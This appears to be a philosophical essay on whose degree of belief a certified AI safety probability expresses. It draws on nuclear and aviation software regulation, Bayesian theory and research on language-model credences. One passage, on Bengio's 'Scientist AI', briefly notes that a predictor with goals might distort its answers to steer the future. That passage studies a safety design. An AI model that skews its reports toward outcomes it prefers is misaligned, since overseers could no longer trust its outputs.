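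The US National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) acknowledges a controversy over whether anyone can accurately assess a failure probability for software, or even whether software fails randomly. The committee nevertheless agreed to accept such a probability in a probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate how much software matters compared with the rest of the plant. Leaving software out would assume that it never fails. An analyst could instead assume that it always fails and design the plant to survive that. For the grid, engineers would then need protections that can withstand the worst command the controller could give.

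The committee also concluded that assigning a failure probability to software is not substantially different from assigning one to many other rare events. One member, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree. The more widely accepted conclusion concerns the relative importance of software, which is not enough for the grid certificate. A rough figure may be enough to show that software matters more than a pump, but the regulator needs to know whether the controller's figure is above or below one in a million.

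At the NRC's request, Brookhaven later brought together an international panel of experts to agree on a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in reactor risk assessments. The panel called software failure "basically a deterministic process" and said probability is used because the variables behind it are not fully known. It also agreed that failure rates and probabilities for software are meaningful. The panel's reason for using probability is close to a degree-of-belief reading, although the number goes into the same calculation as failure rates for pumps and valves.

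Agreeing on how to get the number was harder, and in 2013 the NRC still had no consensus method. Brookhaven chose two methods to develop for a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. One uses experts' judgments about the quality of the development process to estimate how many faults the software contains, then converts that estimate into a failure probability. An NRC advisory subcommittee was sceptical because the experts might be biased and fault density is hard to translate into a failure rate. The other method tests the software on simulated accident conditions, so it depends on how realistic the simulated inputs are.

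Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per demand, provided the tests represent real use and the tester notices every failure. By the same arithmetic, showing that the risk is below one in a million per year would take millions of years of operation without a fatal blackout, as it did for the fleet of controllers.

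The British licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s shows how engineers can work with a weaker reliability claim. The requirement for the emergency shutdown software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler backup system without software was reliable enough. Testing after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

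At one stage of the Sizewell discussions, the experts seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined this kind of argument mathematically. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the probability of failure is below y. In the worst case, all of the doubt falls on software that always fails, and the expert's overall probability of failure is

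x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 might hope to claim 1 in 1,000 with certainty. In the worst case, the formula gives about 1 in 100, ten times higher than that claim. To show that the controller's annual figure is below one in a million, the expert must set a limit below one in a million and have less than a one-in-a-million doubt that it holds. Bishop and colleagues admit that the method is very unforgiving without extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

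Another approach is to ask whether the software can fail at all. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016), a thesis that builds on work by Littlewood and Rushby, calls software *perfect* if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Sufficiently simple software can be perfect, though no one can be certain that it is. Zhao separates two meanings of "probability of perfection". It can be an objective property of a population of programs, such as the share of perfect ones among all those that the same development process might produce. It can also be a person's confidence that one particular program is perfect.

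Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 controllers trained in the same way have no fatal inputs on this grid, and that the remaining one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal blackout each year. The average annual chance across the population is then one in a million. The chance for the controller in the control room is either 0 or 1 in 1,000, but an engineer who knows nothing else about it might reasonably have a credence of one in a million. A formal proof could raise the engineer's confidence in this controller without changing the population average. Whether a controller has fatal inputs also depends on its operating environment, so one that has none today may have some after the company connects a new power station.

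### Assurance levels in aviation

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided assigning probabilities to software failure. In 1997 the National Research Council found that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on a software quality standard, DO-178B, and did not use probabilities of software failure. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps the same approach. Engineers assign the software a level based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how thoroughly the developers must review and test the program and document their work, but it does not give a probability that the program will fail.

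Under a scheme like this, the grid controller would probably be at level A. Its certificate would list the checks the developers carried out, so no one would have to decide whether a deterministic network can have a chance of harm. But the rest of the aircraft has numerical targets, including a limit of one in a billion per hour for some flight-critical systems that contain software. Bishop and colleagues ask how confident a regulator should be that such a system meets its limit when the evidence is that the developers followed the guidelines. They doubt that anyone could ever be convincingly confident of so small a figure.

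## Whose degree of belief a computed probability expresses

The experts consulted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they assigned probabilities to deterministic software because knowledge of it is incomplete. If the grid controller's certified figure also measures incomplete knowledge, it is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and someone should hold it. It is hard to identify who does, because the verifier calculated the figure, 9.1 in 10 million per year, by averaging theories A and B, and no engineer had that number in mind beforehand.

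### Betting prices and preferences

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure belief by what people are prepared to do. The traditional method was to offer someone a bet and find the worst odds they would accept. Ramsey thought this method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to a rich person, and some people like betting while others avoid it.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price, in pounds, at which you would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. If you think the probability of a fatal blackout this year is one in a million, your fair price for a ticket that pays £1 million if one happens is £1. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), de Finetti declared that probability does not exist, meaning that there is none apart from people's opinions.

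In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived degrees of belief from people's preferences among acts, without using prices. An act, in his theory, assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. As Keeling and Street (2024) summarise his theorem in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique credence function. One axiom is transitivity: someone who prefers a first act to a second, and the second to a third, must prefer the first to the third. To find an engineer's credence, we could ask whether she would rather win a prize if the controller causes a fatal blackout or if a blind draw from an urn of a million balls picks the one marked ball.

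### A sure loss of 20p

Ramsey and de Finetti argued that credences should obey the probability axioms, because otherwise a bookmaker could sell a person a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (a *Dutch book*).

Suppose an engineer thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 million if the year's first fatal blackout falls in winter. She thinks 40p is fair for a ticket that pays the same if it falls later in the year, and £1.20 for one that pays the same if there is a fatal blackout at any time in the year. A bookmaker sells her the whole-year ticket and buys the other two from her at these prices.

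| | No fatal blackout | First one in winter | First one later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket prices (−£1.20 + £1.00) | −20p | −20p | −20p |
| Whole-year ticket | 0 | +£1 million | +£1 million |
| Winter ticket she sold | 0 | −£1 million | 0 |
| Later ticket she sold | 0 | 0 | −£1 million |
| Total | −20p | −20p | −20p |

If her whole-year price were £1, the bookmaker would gain nothing. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) explains de Finetti's proof of the general result that forecasts for a finite collection of events are *coherent*, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

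The engineer could refuse to bet, or accept each bet alone but not all three together. Defenders of the argument reply that her prices are inconsistent even if she never loses money. She has priced a whole-year ticket differently from the other two tickets combined, although they pay in exactly the same cases.

Degrees of belief can also be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

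### Bets on a disaster

The price someone will pay for a ticket measures her credence only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event occurs. After a fatal blackout, a shopkeeper whose stock has spoiled may need the money more than before. Suppose her credence in the blackout is one in a million, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her if it happened. She would then pay £2 for a ticket that pays £1 million in a blackout. Someone who sees only her choices can't tell her apart from a person whose credence is two in a million and who values a pound the same either way. Savage's derivation of a unique credence function depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state.

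If a disaster kills everyone or ends the use of money, a ticket that pays out when it happens is worthless, even to someone sure that it will happen. The person who doubts the disaster can instead pay first and be repaid with extra if it doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, $100, which Yudkowsky must repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This works tolerably for large probabilities. If the probability is one in a million per year, someone lending £1 million for a year should ask for about £1 extra to cover the risk of never being repaid. Ordinary interest on that loan at 4% is £40,000, and changing the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point changes the interest by £100, so the £1 is too small to detect in the rate the lender asks for.

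Even where payment is no problem, money gives people little reason to report such small credences accurately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes the usual method, the Brier score. A forecaster who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. The expected payment is highest when x is the forecaster's real credence p, and any other answer costs (x − p)² dollars on average. Someone with a credence of one in a million who announces 1 in 100,000 therefore loses, on average, less than a ten-billionth of a dollar. With a billion-dollar prize, the same tenfold exaggeration would cost about 8 cents.

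Few people have credences as precise as the certificate requires. An engineer may be sure that a fatal blackout is less likely than a fire in her own house this year, yet have no settled opinion about where the blackout's probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Ramsey expected this problem and compared his theory with Newton's mechanics, which is useful although known to be false. An approximate theory is good enough for a credence of one half, but the certificate depends on the difference between 9 and 10 in 10 million.

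### The designers

The designers wrote down theories A and B and gave them equal weights, and the computed probability follows from those choices and the data. It is natural to regard that probability as the designers' credence. David Lewis devised an argument that anyone who plans to revise their credences other than by Bayes' theorem is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss. The designers' prior and the data therefore commit them to a credence of 9.1 in 10 million.

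People can be committed to a probability without holding that degree of belief, just as they are committed to consequences of their axioms that they haven't proved. Savage noted in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could fully obey his theory of personal probability only by calculating the digit.

I also doubt that the designers ever believed the prior. Equal weights imply a 5% probability of a fatal blackout in the first year, and nobody who believed that would connect the controller to a grid. They presumably chose equal weights for convenience. If their actual prior weight for the relay fault (theory B) had been 1 in 1,000, the same data would have reduced it to about 9 in a billion. The computed probability would then be about 11 in a billion, more than 80 times lower.

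Suppose the controller causes a fatal blackout in its second year. On this reading, the designers were very confident and turned out to be wrong, though their confidence may have been reasonable, since improbable events sometimes happen. The designers are also the ones entitled to revise the figure, which is awkward for a regulator. If they decide that their prior never reflected their real opinion, the certified figure should change too, and a developer who needs a licence has a reason to reconsider only in ways that lower it.

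A verifier that samples theories only approximates the probability that the designers' prior and data support, and its figure may be far off. The approximation doesn't change the designers' own opinions, but if the designers adopt the figure, their opinions can become incoherent.

### The machine

Perhaps the credence belongs to the computer that calculated it. Most research on whether machines have credences concerns large language models. Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who think a credence is a real mental state that causes behaviour together with desires, from behaviourists, who think it is a formal quantity that we derive from consistent choices. They think researchers who attribute credences to language models are referring to real mental states, and that language models plausibly have them, though the evidence so far is inconclusive.

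Keeling and Street are more doubtful about the measurements. Researchers may ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, ask the question 100 times and count the answers, or read off the probability the network gives to the word "True". But a user can make the model look surer of everything by lowering the temperature setting, so the count partly reflects the user's choice. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, but they see no established mechanism by which credences would shape the distribution of answers. Even if there were one, measuring a credence of one in a million by counting would take millions of trials.

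Herrmann and Levinstein reject bets and scoring rules as ways to measure a language model's degrees of belief, because a model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. They recommend looking for an internal representation that is *accurate* on questions where we know the answers, *coherent*, *uniform* across subjects, and *used* to produce the model's output. Each is a matter of degree. Other researchers had trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to read from a model's internal activity whether the model took a sentence to be true. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently detected a feature that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

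Newer work finds more structure in the models' behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred a single degree of belief from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

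On one philosophical view, a system has certain beliefs if assuming that it is rational and holds them predicts its actions well enough. Capable models come close to meeting this condition. It is less clear what holds the belief, because Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief changes while it reasons about a case. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a single running copy rather than to the underlying model. A certificate stating a machine's credence might then have to identify the running copy.

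Language models' probabilities are not yet coherent enough for the scale a certificate needs. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee against each model, per unit staked. The average was about 0.002 for the most coherent model and 0.2 for the least. To make a set of probabilities coherent, at least one of them must change by this amount or more. Even for the most coherent model, the average is 2,000 times the certificate's limit. Andrews and Sarkar asked for only four decimal places, so a probability of one in a million would have been rounded to 0.0000.

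*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests AI agents for three kinds of Dutch book. An agent assessing the grid would fail if it gave different probabilities to "a fatal blackout" and "a power cut in which someone dies", if it gave a higher probability to a blackout in August than to a blackout at any time that year, or if its probabilities for a blackout and for no blackout didn't add up to 1.

Unlike a chatbot, the grid's verifier has an explicit variable for the weight of theory B, so we don't need a probe to find it. If the computation is exact, the verifier's figures are coherent by construction, and it passes or fails the controller based on them. An auditor could check the accuracy of its figures for electricity demand and voltage, but hardly for fatal blackouts. The verifier therefore does fairly well by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, which they wrote for language models. A spreadsheet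 with the same two theories would do equally well, though few people would say that a spreadsheet has beliefs about relays.

If the probability expresses the machine's own degree of belief, then when harm occurs it is the machine that was mistaken, and the residents have nobody to question. Only new data or retraining can revise the figure, so a regulator who disagrees can reject it but can't revise it by changing her own view.

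### How approximation breaks coherence

Approximation matters most when the probability expresses the machine's own credence. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call a predictor coherent if its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible set of new data, weighted by how probable it now considers each set. Exact Bayesian updating guarantees coherence, but most machine-learning models don't update exactly and so lack that guarantee.

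Suppose engineers are about to test a relay. Under theory A it will respond promptly, and under theory B it is equally likely to respond promptly or late. B has a weight of 0.000009, so the verifier's probability of a late response is 4.5 in a million. A late response would rule out A and raise the figure to 1 in 10. A prompt one would lower it to 4.6 in 10 million. The weighted average is

0.0000045 × 0.1 + 0.9999955 × 0.00000046 ≈ 0.00000091

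which is the present figure, so the verifier is coherent. Now suppose its learned approximation underreacts to surprises, and a late response would raise B's weight only to one half. The expected figure after the test falls to about 6.9 in 10 million, a quarter below the figure on the certificate.

Reason and colleagues prove that the most a bettor can be sure of winning is D/(1 + D) of the predictor's initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the present prediction and the expected future one. For a yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities. For the grid, the guaranteed loss is at most about 23p in every £1 million. The incoherence is large compared with the certified figure, but the loss is so small that a general test for incoherence could easily miss it.

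Incoherence can affect decisions too. Researchers commonly choose the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about a prediction. Several formulas for this are equivalent if the model is coherent. For every approximate model that Reason and colleagues studied, the formulas often led to different choices of data. Two engineers using the same verifier could therefore inspect different relays just because their software used different formulas. How much the disagreement hurt performance depended mostly on the model's accuracy, and a coherent model can be badly inaccurate.

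### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would only produce probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over them. The system should have no goals, because if it preferred a particular future, it might distort its answers to bring that future about. Every question has a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)", which the inference machine approximates.

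This makes it strange to attribute a credence to the machine. Ramsey and Savage derive credences from preferences, and the design tries to leave preferences out. A predictor that doesn't care whether it wins or loses a bet has no price it would consider fair for that bet. Mentalists who define credences by how they combine with desires to cause action face the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein leave more room for such a machine to have beliefs, because they allow that true beliefs could explain a model's success even if it has no desires.

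The prior in this proposal doesn't express anyone's opinion either. A theory's prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it in some chosen language. If each bit halves the weight and theory B takes 20 more bits than theory A, B starts with about a millionth of A's weight, regardless of what engineers think about relays.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further. It calls the predictor "honest", meaning that its outputs depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the effects of its answers. The paper treats most written sources as evidence that somebody claimed something. An entry in the grid company's log would enter the data as "the company reported no fatal blackout in 2031", and the predictor would still have to estimate whether there was one. This guards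 against trusting careless records and against imitating the people who wrote them.

An outsider could easily confuse three probabilities: the predictor's output Q, the exact Bayesian posterior P_n that Q approximates, and the distribution P* that actually generates the data. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but P_n can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are too few or the models are wrong. The safety guarantee is relative to P_n, so if no theory in the model includes ice on the lines, Q can match P_n exactly and still put the probability of harm far too low.

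Their main theorem bounds a different probability, that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes, such as a fatal blackout caused by a fault that the data never revealed.

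In this design Q is an estimate of P_n, so if the machine believes anything, its belief may be about the result of a long calculation, like an accountant's estimate of what a column of figures adds up to. The 9.1 in 10 million would then express the degree of belief of whatever would hold P_n as its credence.

### The certifying body

The figure might express the certifying body's degree of belief, because the body's name is on the certificate. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguishes two attitudes that such a body could take. To *believe* something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To *accept* something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in reasoning and action, which, unlike believing, we can choose to do. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while privately doubting it.

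In the same way, the body could accept that the probability is below one in a million when it issues the licence, even if none of its staff has a credence that low. It could also decline to use that premise when deciding, for example, how many emergency generators the hospitals need. Acceptance suits institutions because they have procedures but no feelings. But if the body only accepts the certified figure, residents can't learn from it how confident anyone is that they are safe.

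A body might have a credence of its own if we could combine those of its members. Suppose three members put the annual probability of a fatal blackout at 1 in 100 million, 1 in 2 million and 1 in 1,000. The controller passes by majority vote, but it fails if we take the ordinary average, about 1 in 3,000, or the geometric average (the cube root of the three multiplied together), about 1.7 in a million. The members' beliefs are the same in each case, so it would be odd if the group's belief were different.

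Averaging also causes a problem when members learn something new, because the result depends on whether they update before or after averaging. Suppose two members give theory B weights of one half and one tenth, then learn something half as probable under B as under A. B gets 19.3% if they update separately and then average, but 17.6% if they average first and then update. A body that averages opinions can thus be incoherent over time even when every calculation is exact. Taking a geometric average of the weights and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 avoids this, but then a single member who gives B zero weight reduces the group's weight on B to zero.

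The certifying body does have authority over one part of the figure that the evidence can't settle, which is what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2024 guardrail paper, allow a safety specification in ordinary language and include any ambiguity about "harm" in the posterior along with the other uncertainties. Suppose a patient dies two days after a blackout, when a hospital's generator fails. If such deaths count as harm, the probability is 3 in a million; if they don't, it is 0.5 in a million. Giving the two readings equal weight yields 1.75 in a million. No measurement of the grid would show which reading is right, but the certifying body can choose one.

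If harm occurs, a body that merely accepted the figure can't be faulted for holding a false belief, but it may have acted recklessly. We would judge it by whether the figure was a sensible premise for a licence. The body can withdraw the premise at any time, even without new data. Approximation errors don't make its position incoherent as long as the premises it accepts are consistent with each other. Cohen holds that people who accept premises should also accept the consequences they recognise, so the body couldn't accept 0.6 in a million for winter, 0.6 in a million for the rest of the year and one in a million for the whole year.

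### An ideal reasoner

We could also read the figure as the credence of an imaginary reasoner who started with equal weights on A and B, saw the grid's data and made no mistakes in arithmetic. This reading fits the "unique correct probability" of the Scientist AI proposal and the posterior P_n. The reasoner stays coherent whatever the verifier does. A practical advantage over the other readings is that a second laboratory with the same theories, prior and data can check the figure, and any error from approximation counts as an ordinary error of calculation.

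Only new data can revise such a credence. If the designers change their prior, they are describing a different reasoner. If a fatal blackout occurs, the ideal reasoner immediately raises its weight on theory B to about 99%. It made no error of reasoning, although the people who chose to rely on it may have made an error.

The word "ideal" is the weak point, because it constrains the reasoner's calculation but not the prior. A reasoner who starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 on the relay fault is equally ideal and arrives at a figure 80 times lower. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a similar problem for the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who defined probability by cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of". Hájek asks who "we" are, since different people are undecided about different things. Unless only one prior is reasonable, there are many ideal reasoners,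 and the certificate reports the degree of belief of one of them.

### Nobody

The philosopher Jan Sprenger, in *Conditional Degrees of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (2020), reads the probabilities in a Bayesian model as how confident we would be of an event, such as a blackout, on the supposition that the model holds. On this reading, no one has to actually believe the figure. Similarly, a physicist can say how far a ball would roll on a frictionless surface without believing that such a surface exists.

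On this view the certificate means: if the grid were as the world model describes, a fatal blackout this year would deserve a credence of 9.1 in 10 million. An engineer can agree and still be more worried. Suppose she gives the model a 1% probability of being seriously wrong, and thinks that in that case the probability of a fatal blackout would be 1 in 10,000. Her own credence is then

0.99 × 0.00000091 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000019

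or 1.9 in a million. She would refuse a licence that depended on her own credence, though she has no quarrel with the certificate.

If harm comes by a route that the model leaves out, the condition has failed, so nobody's conditional credence was wrong. De Finetti measured conditional credences with bets in which everyone gets their stake back if the condition is false. No short list of theories describes a grid exactly, so bets on the certificate would always be refunded. Sprenger avoids this by treating the supposition as a hypothetical, but it is still hard to hold anyone to the certificate. Approximation is harmless in principle here, because it only means that we have miscalculated what the supposition implies. Anyone may replace the model, and the result is a new conditional figure.

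People with very different opinions can agree that if theory B is true, the chance of a blackout is 1 in 10. But someone who supposes only that either A or B is true must still decide how much weight to give each. Unless those weights, the prior, are part of what we suppose, the resulting probability of a blackout expresses the degree of belief of whoever chose them.

### Priors as parts of a model that can fail

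The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi treat the prior in this way. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), they describe it as one of the model's assumptions, to be tested together with the rest. We simulate data from the fitted model, compare them with the real data, and discard or repair the model if the two differ too much. Gelman and Shalizi reject the view that Bayesian inference steadily shifts belief towards the true theory.

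The equal weights on A and B would fail such a test before any data arrive, since they imply fatal blackouts in 5% of first years, and engineers know that new controllers don't kill people that often. The posterior could also fail. Suppose both theories imply that relays respond late independently of each other, but one hot afternoon 20 of them respond late together. The posterior could still give A a weight above 0.9999, because B explains the afternoon no better. But simulated years would hardly ever contain such an afternoon, so the engineers would see that they needed a third theory, C, which Bayes' theorem can't supply.

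Gelman and Shalizi would let scientists revise the figure whenever a check fails, even though the revision breaks coherence with the old prior. If shared relay faults caused a blackout, they would blame a model that had not been checked hard enough. Their method works less well on the harm itself, because a few decades without a fatal blackout are too short a record to reveal that a model's estimate of this risk is wrong by a factor of 100.

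In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2019), the philosopher Olav Vassend asks what the weights mean if we already know that every theory is false. He calls this the *interpretive problem*. No engineer thinks that a few equations capture every relay and customer, and if we are sure that theory A is false, its weight of 0.999991 can't be our confidence that it is true. One solution is to make a supposition like Sprenger's. The other is to interpret the weight as confidence that A is closer to the truth than its rivals.

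Closeness depends on what we want the theory for. A might be closest in its forecasts of demand and B closest in its forecasts of blackouts, so the same data could give B a tiny weight or a large one, depending on which forecasts we care about. Vassend concludes that practical interests help determine which probabilities are rational. The grid example would raise a further problem, which he doesn't need for his conclusion. The verifier multiplies B's weight by the 1 in 10 chance that B gives to a blackout. If B is only the closest theory, the real chance may not be 1 in 10, and the product is then no longer obviously anyone's credence in a blackout, even under ideal conditions.

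### What orthodox subjectivists reply

Subjectivists in the tradition of de Finetti and Savage have an answer to each of these points. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised never giving a prior probability of zero to anything that could be true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish church to consider that it might be mistaken. For the grid, this means adding a theory called "something else" with a small weight. But it is hard to say how probable the data, or a fatal blackout, would be under "something else". The engineer who gave the missing possibilities a weight of 1%, and a fatal blackout a probability of 1 in 10,000 under them, was guessing at both numbers, and together they more than doubled her figure.

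De Finetti could dismiss the interpretive problem. He proved that if you think the order of a series of results makes no difference, your credences about the results are the same as if you had averaged over unknown chances. The weights on A and B may therefore be just a convenient way to write down opinions about observable events such as stuck relays and blackouts. It doesn't matter that both theories are false, because someone has to hold 9.1 in 10 million as their degree of belief, but nobody has to believe either theory.

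Subjectivists can also use Gelman and Shalizi's checks, but they explain them differently. If simulated years look absurd to the engineers who chose the prior, the engineers have learned that the prior never expressed their opinion. They should then state that opinion properly, and correcting a misstatement isn't incoherent. I find this convincing for the 5% first-year risk, but less so for the 20 late relays, since the engineers may have sincerely believed until then that relays fail independently.

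For a subjectivist, every credence belongs to someone. De Finetti defined a probability as the price a person considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The regulator could still use the verifier's output as evidence, as a doctor uses a thermometer reading, but she would have to form her own credence. If the controller then caused a fatal blackout, the regulator would be the one who had been confident and wrong.

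## Whether rules for choosing priors make the figure impersonal

*Objective Bayesians* think that reason, or at least a fixed rule, can determine the prior, so not every credence has to belong to a person. Two laboratories with the same rule, theories and data would then compute the same figure, and it would not be either laboratory's opinion. The grid's certificate would benefit from such a rule, because lowering the prior weight of theory B from one half to 1 in 1,000 cut the computed probability by a factor of more than 80.

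In 1931 the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys held that a proposition has only one probability given a set of data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong (Kass and Wasserman, 1996, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*).

### Equal weights

The oldest rule is the *principle of indifference*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921 and criticised. If we know of no reason to favour any of n alternatives, it gives each a probability of 1/n. For theories A and B, this produces the equal weights that the designers chose.

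The rule works well for a prize hidden behind one of three doors. On a grid, it isn't clear how to count the alternatives. Suppose engineers notice that theory B covers two possible faults, one in the main relays and one in the backups, and split it into two theories that each make the same predictions as B. With three theories at 1/3 each, the prior odds of a fault are two to one instead of even. The same data now leave the faults with a total weight of 0.000018, and the figure rises to 1.8 in a million. The controller now misses the one-in-a-million limit, although the engineers have learned nothing new about it.

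Quantities that vary continuously cause a similar problem, which the mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference about side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot. These cubes also have faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot and volumes of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot. Indifference about area gives the same cubes a probability of 1/4, and indifference about volume gives them 1/8.

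Suppose an engineer knows only that the controller's rate of fatal blackouts is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 per year. She can be indifferent in several ways:

| What she spreads the weight evenly over | Probability that the rate is below one in a million | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.001% | 1 in 20 |
| The rate's order of magnitude | 37.5% | 1 in 184 |
| The average time between blackouts | 99.9% | 1 in 54 million |

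If she chooses the last row, the controller qualifies for its certificate before anyone has switched it on.

### Maximum entropy

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes generalised indifference to cases in which we know something. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

is larger the more evenly they are spread. Jaynes's rule selects the probabilities with the largest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we know nothing, a finite list of theories gets equal weights.

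Suppose the designers learn from other regions that the risk of a fatal blackout in a new controller's first year averages 1 in 1,000. With only A and B on the list, B must have a weight of about 1%. Now suppose they add a middling theory, under which the risk is 1 in 100. Many sets of weights fit, and maximum entropy selects about 90% for A, 10% for the middling theory and 3 in 10 billion for B, because it makes weights fall exponentially as the risk rises. Adding the middling theory has therefore cut the weight of B, the most dangerous theory, from about 1% to almost zero.

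*Controlling principles for prior probability assignments in nuclear risk assessment* (1986) proposes choosing priors by rules based on maximum uncertainty, which need only the information required for a simple bounding analysis. The proposal is a response to the criticism that risk assessments rely on inscrutable expert judgments that look more precise than they are.

For continuous quantities, Jaynes added an invariance condition, which says that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems if we have the same knowledge in both. One engineer may measure the blackout rate per year and another per second. If neither knows anything else, their priors should have the same form, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate, satisfies this. This prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude. An engineer who works with the average time between blackouts gets the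 same answer, so the condition removes Bertrand's problem for rates.

### Williamson's defence

The philosopher Jon Williamson gives a more general argument in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010). He proposes that credences should obey the probability axioms, fit what the evidence indicates about physical chances, and otherwise be spread evenly over the basic possibilities. He justifies the last requirement by caution, because extreme credences tend to lead to risky actions, whereas evenly spread ones limit the worst-case expected loss.

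Suppose the evidence shows only that the yearly chance of a fatal blackout is at most 1 in 1,000. Williamson's rule sets the credence as close to one half as that evidence allows, which is 1 in 1,000. Under this rule, a figure below one in a million requires evidence that the chance itself is that low. The rule is therefore much less useful to a developer than the designers' averaging, but safer for the residents.

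Williamson accepts that the basic possibilities depend on the language in which someone describes the world. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to derive probabilities from logic, met the same difficulty. For a year that can turn out in k different ways (at least three), his formula for the probability of one of them is

(s₁ + c/k) / (s + c)

where s is the number of years observed and s₁ the number that turned out that way. Suppose a year can have no blackout, a harmless one or a fatal one. After forty years without a fatal blackout, the probability of one next year is 1 in 43 if c is 3, and 1 in 403 if c is 0.3. Carnap left c open. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that scientists also change their language as they learn, which changes these probabilities too.

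A prior might be impersonal even without a rule. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks we can sensibly ask how probable a scientific hypothesis is on the present evidence, whatever anyone believes. If the grid's evidence supports theory B to some definite degree, that degree would be the right weight for B. But without a formula for calculating that degree, no verifier could use it to compute the certificate.

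### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same result however we express the unknown quantity. It starts from the *Fisher information* I(λ), which measures how sharply the planned observations would distinguish λ from nearby values. The prior is proportional to its square root:

prior(λ) ∝ √I(λ)

For events that occur at a constant rate λ over T years, I(λ) = T/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ. If we apply the rule to the average time between blackouts and convert the result back to a rate, we get 1/√λ again.

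Jeffreys didn't always follow this rule. For a quantity that can be any positive number, he also had a simpler prior, proportional to 1 over the quantity. He rejected the rule when measurements have an unknown mean and spread, because with 30 observations it would make us no less certain of each mean when we estimate ten means than when we estimate one.

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo, later with James Berger, developed *reference priors*. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, looks for the prior under which repeated data could teach us the most about the quantity of interest θ. The expected gain is

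E[log(posterior(θ) / prior(θ))]

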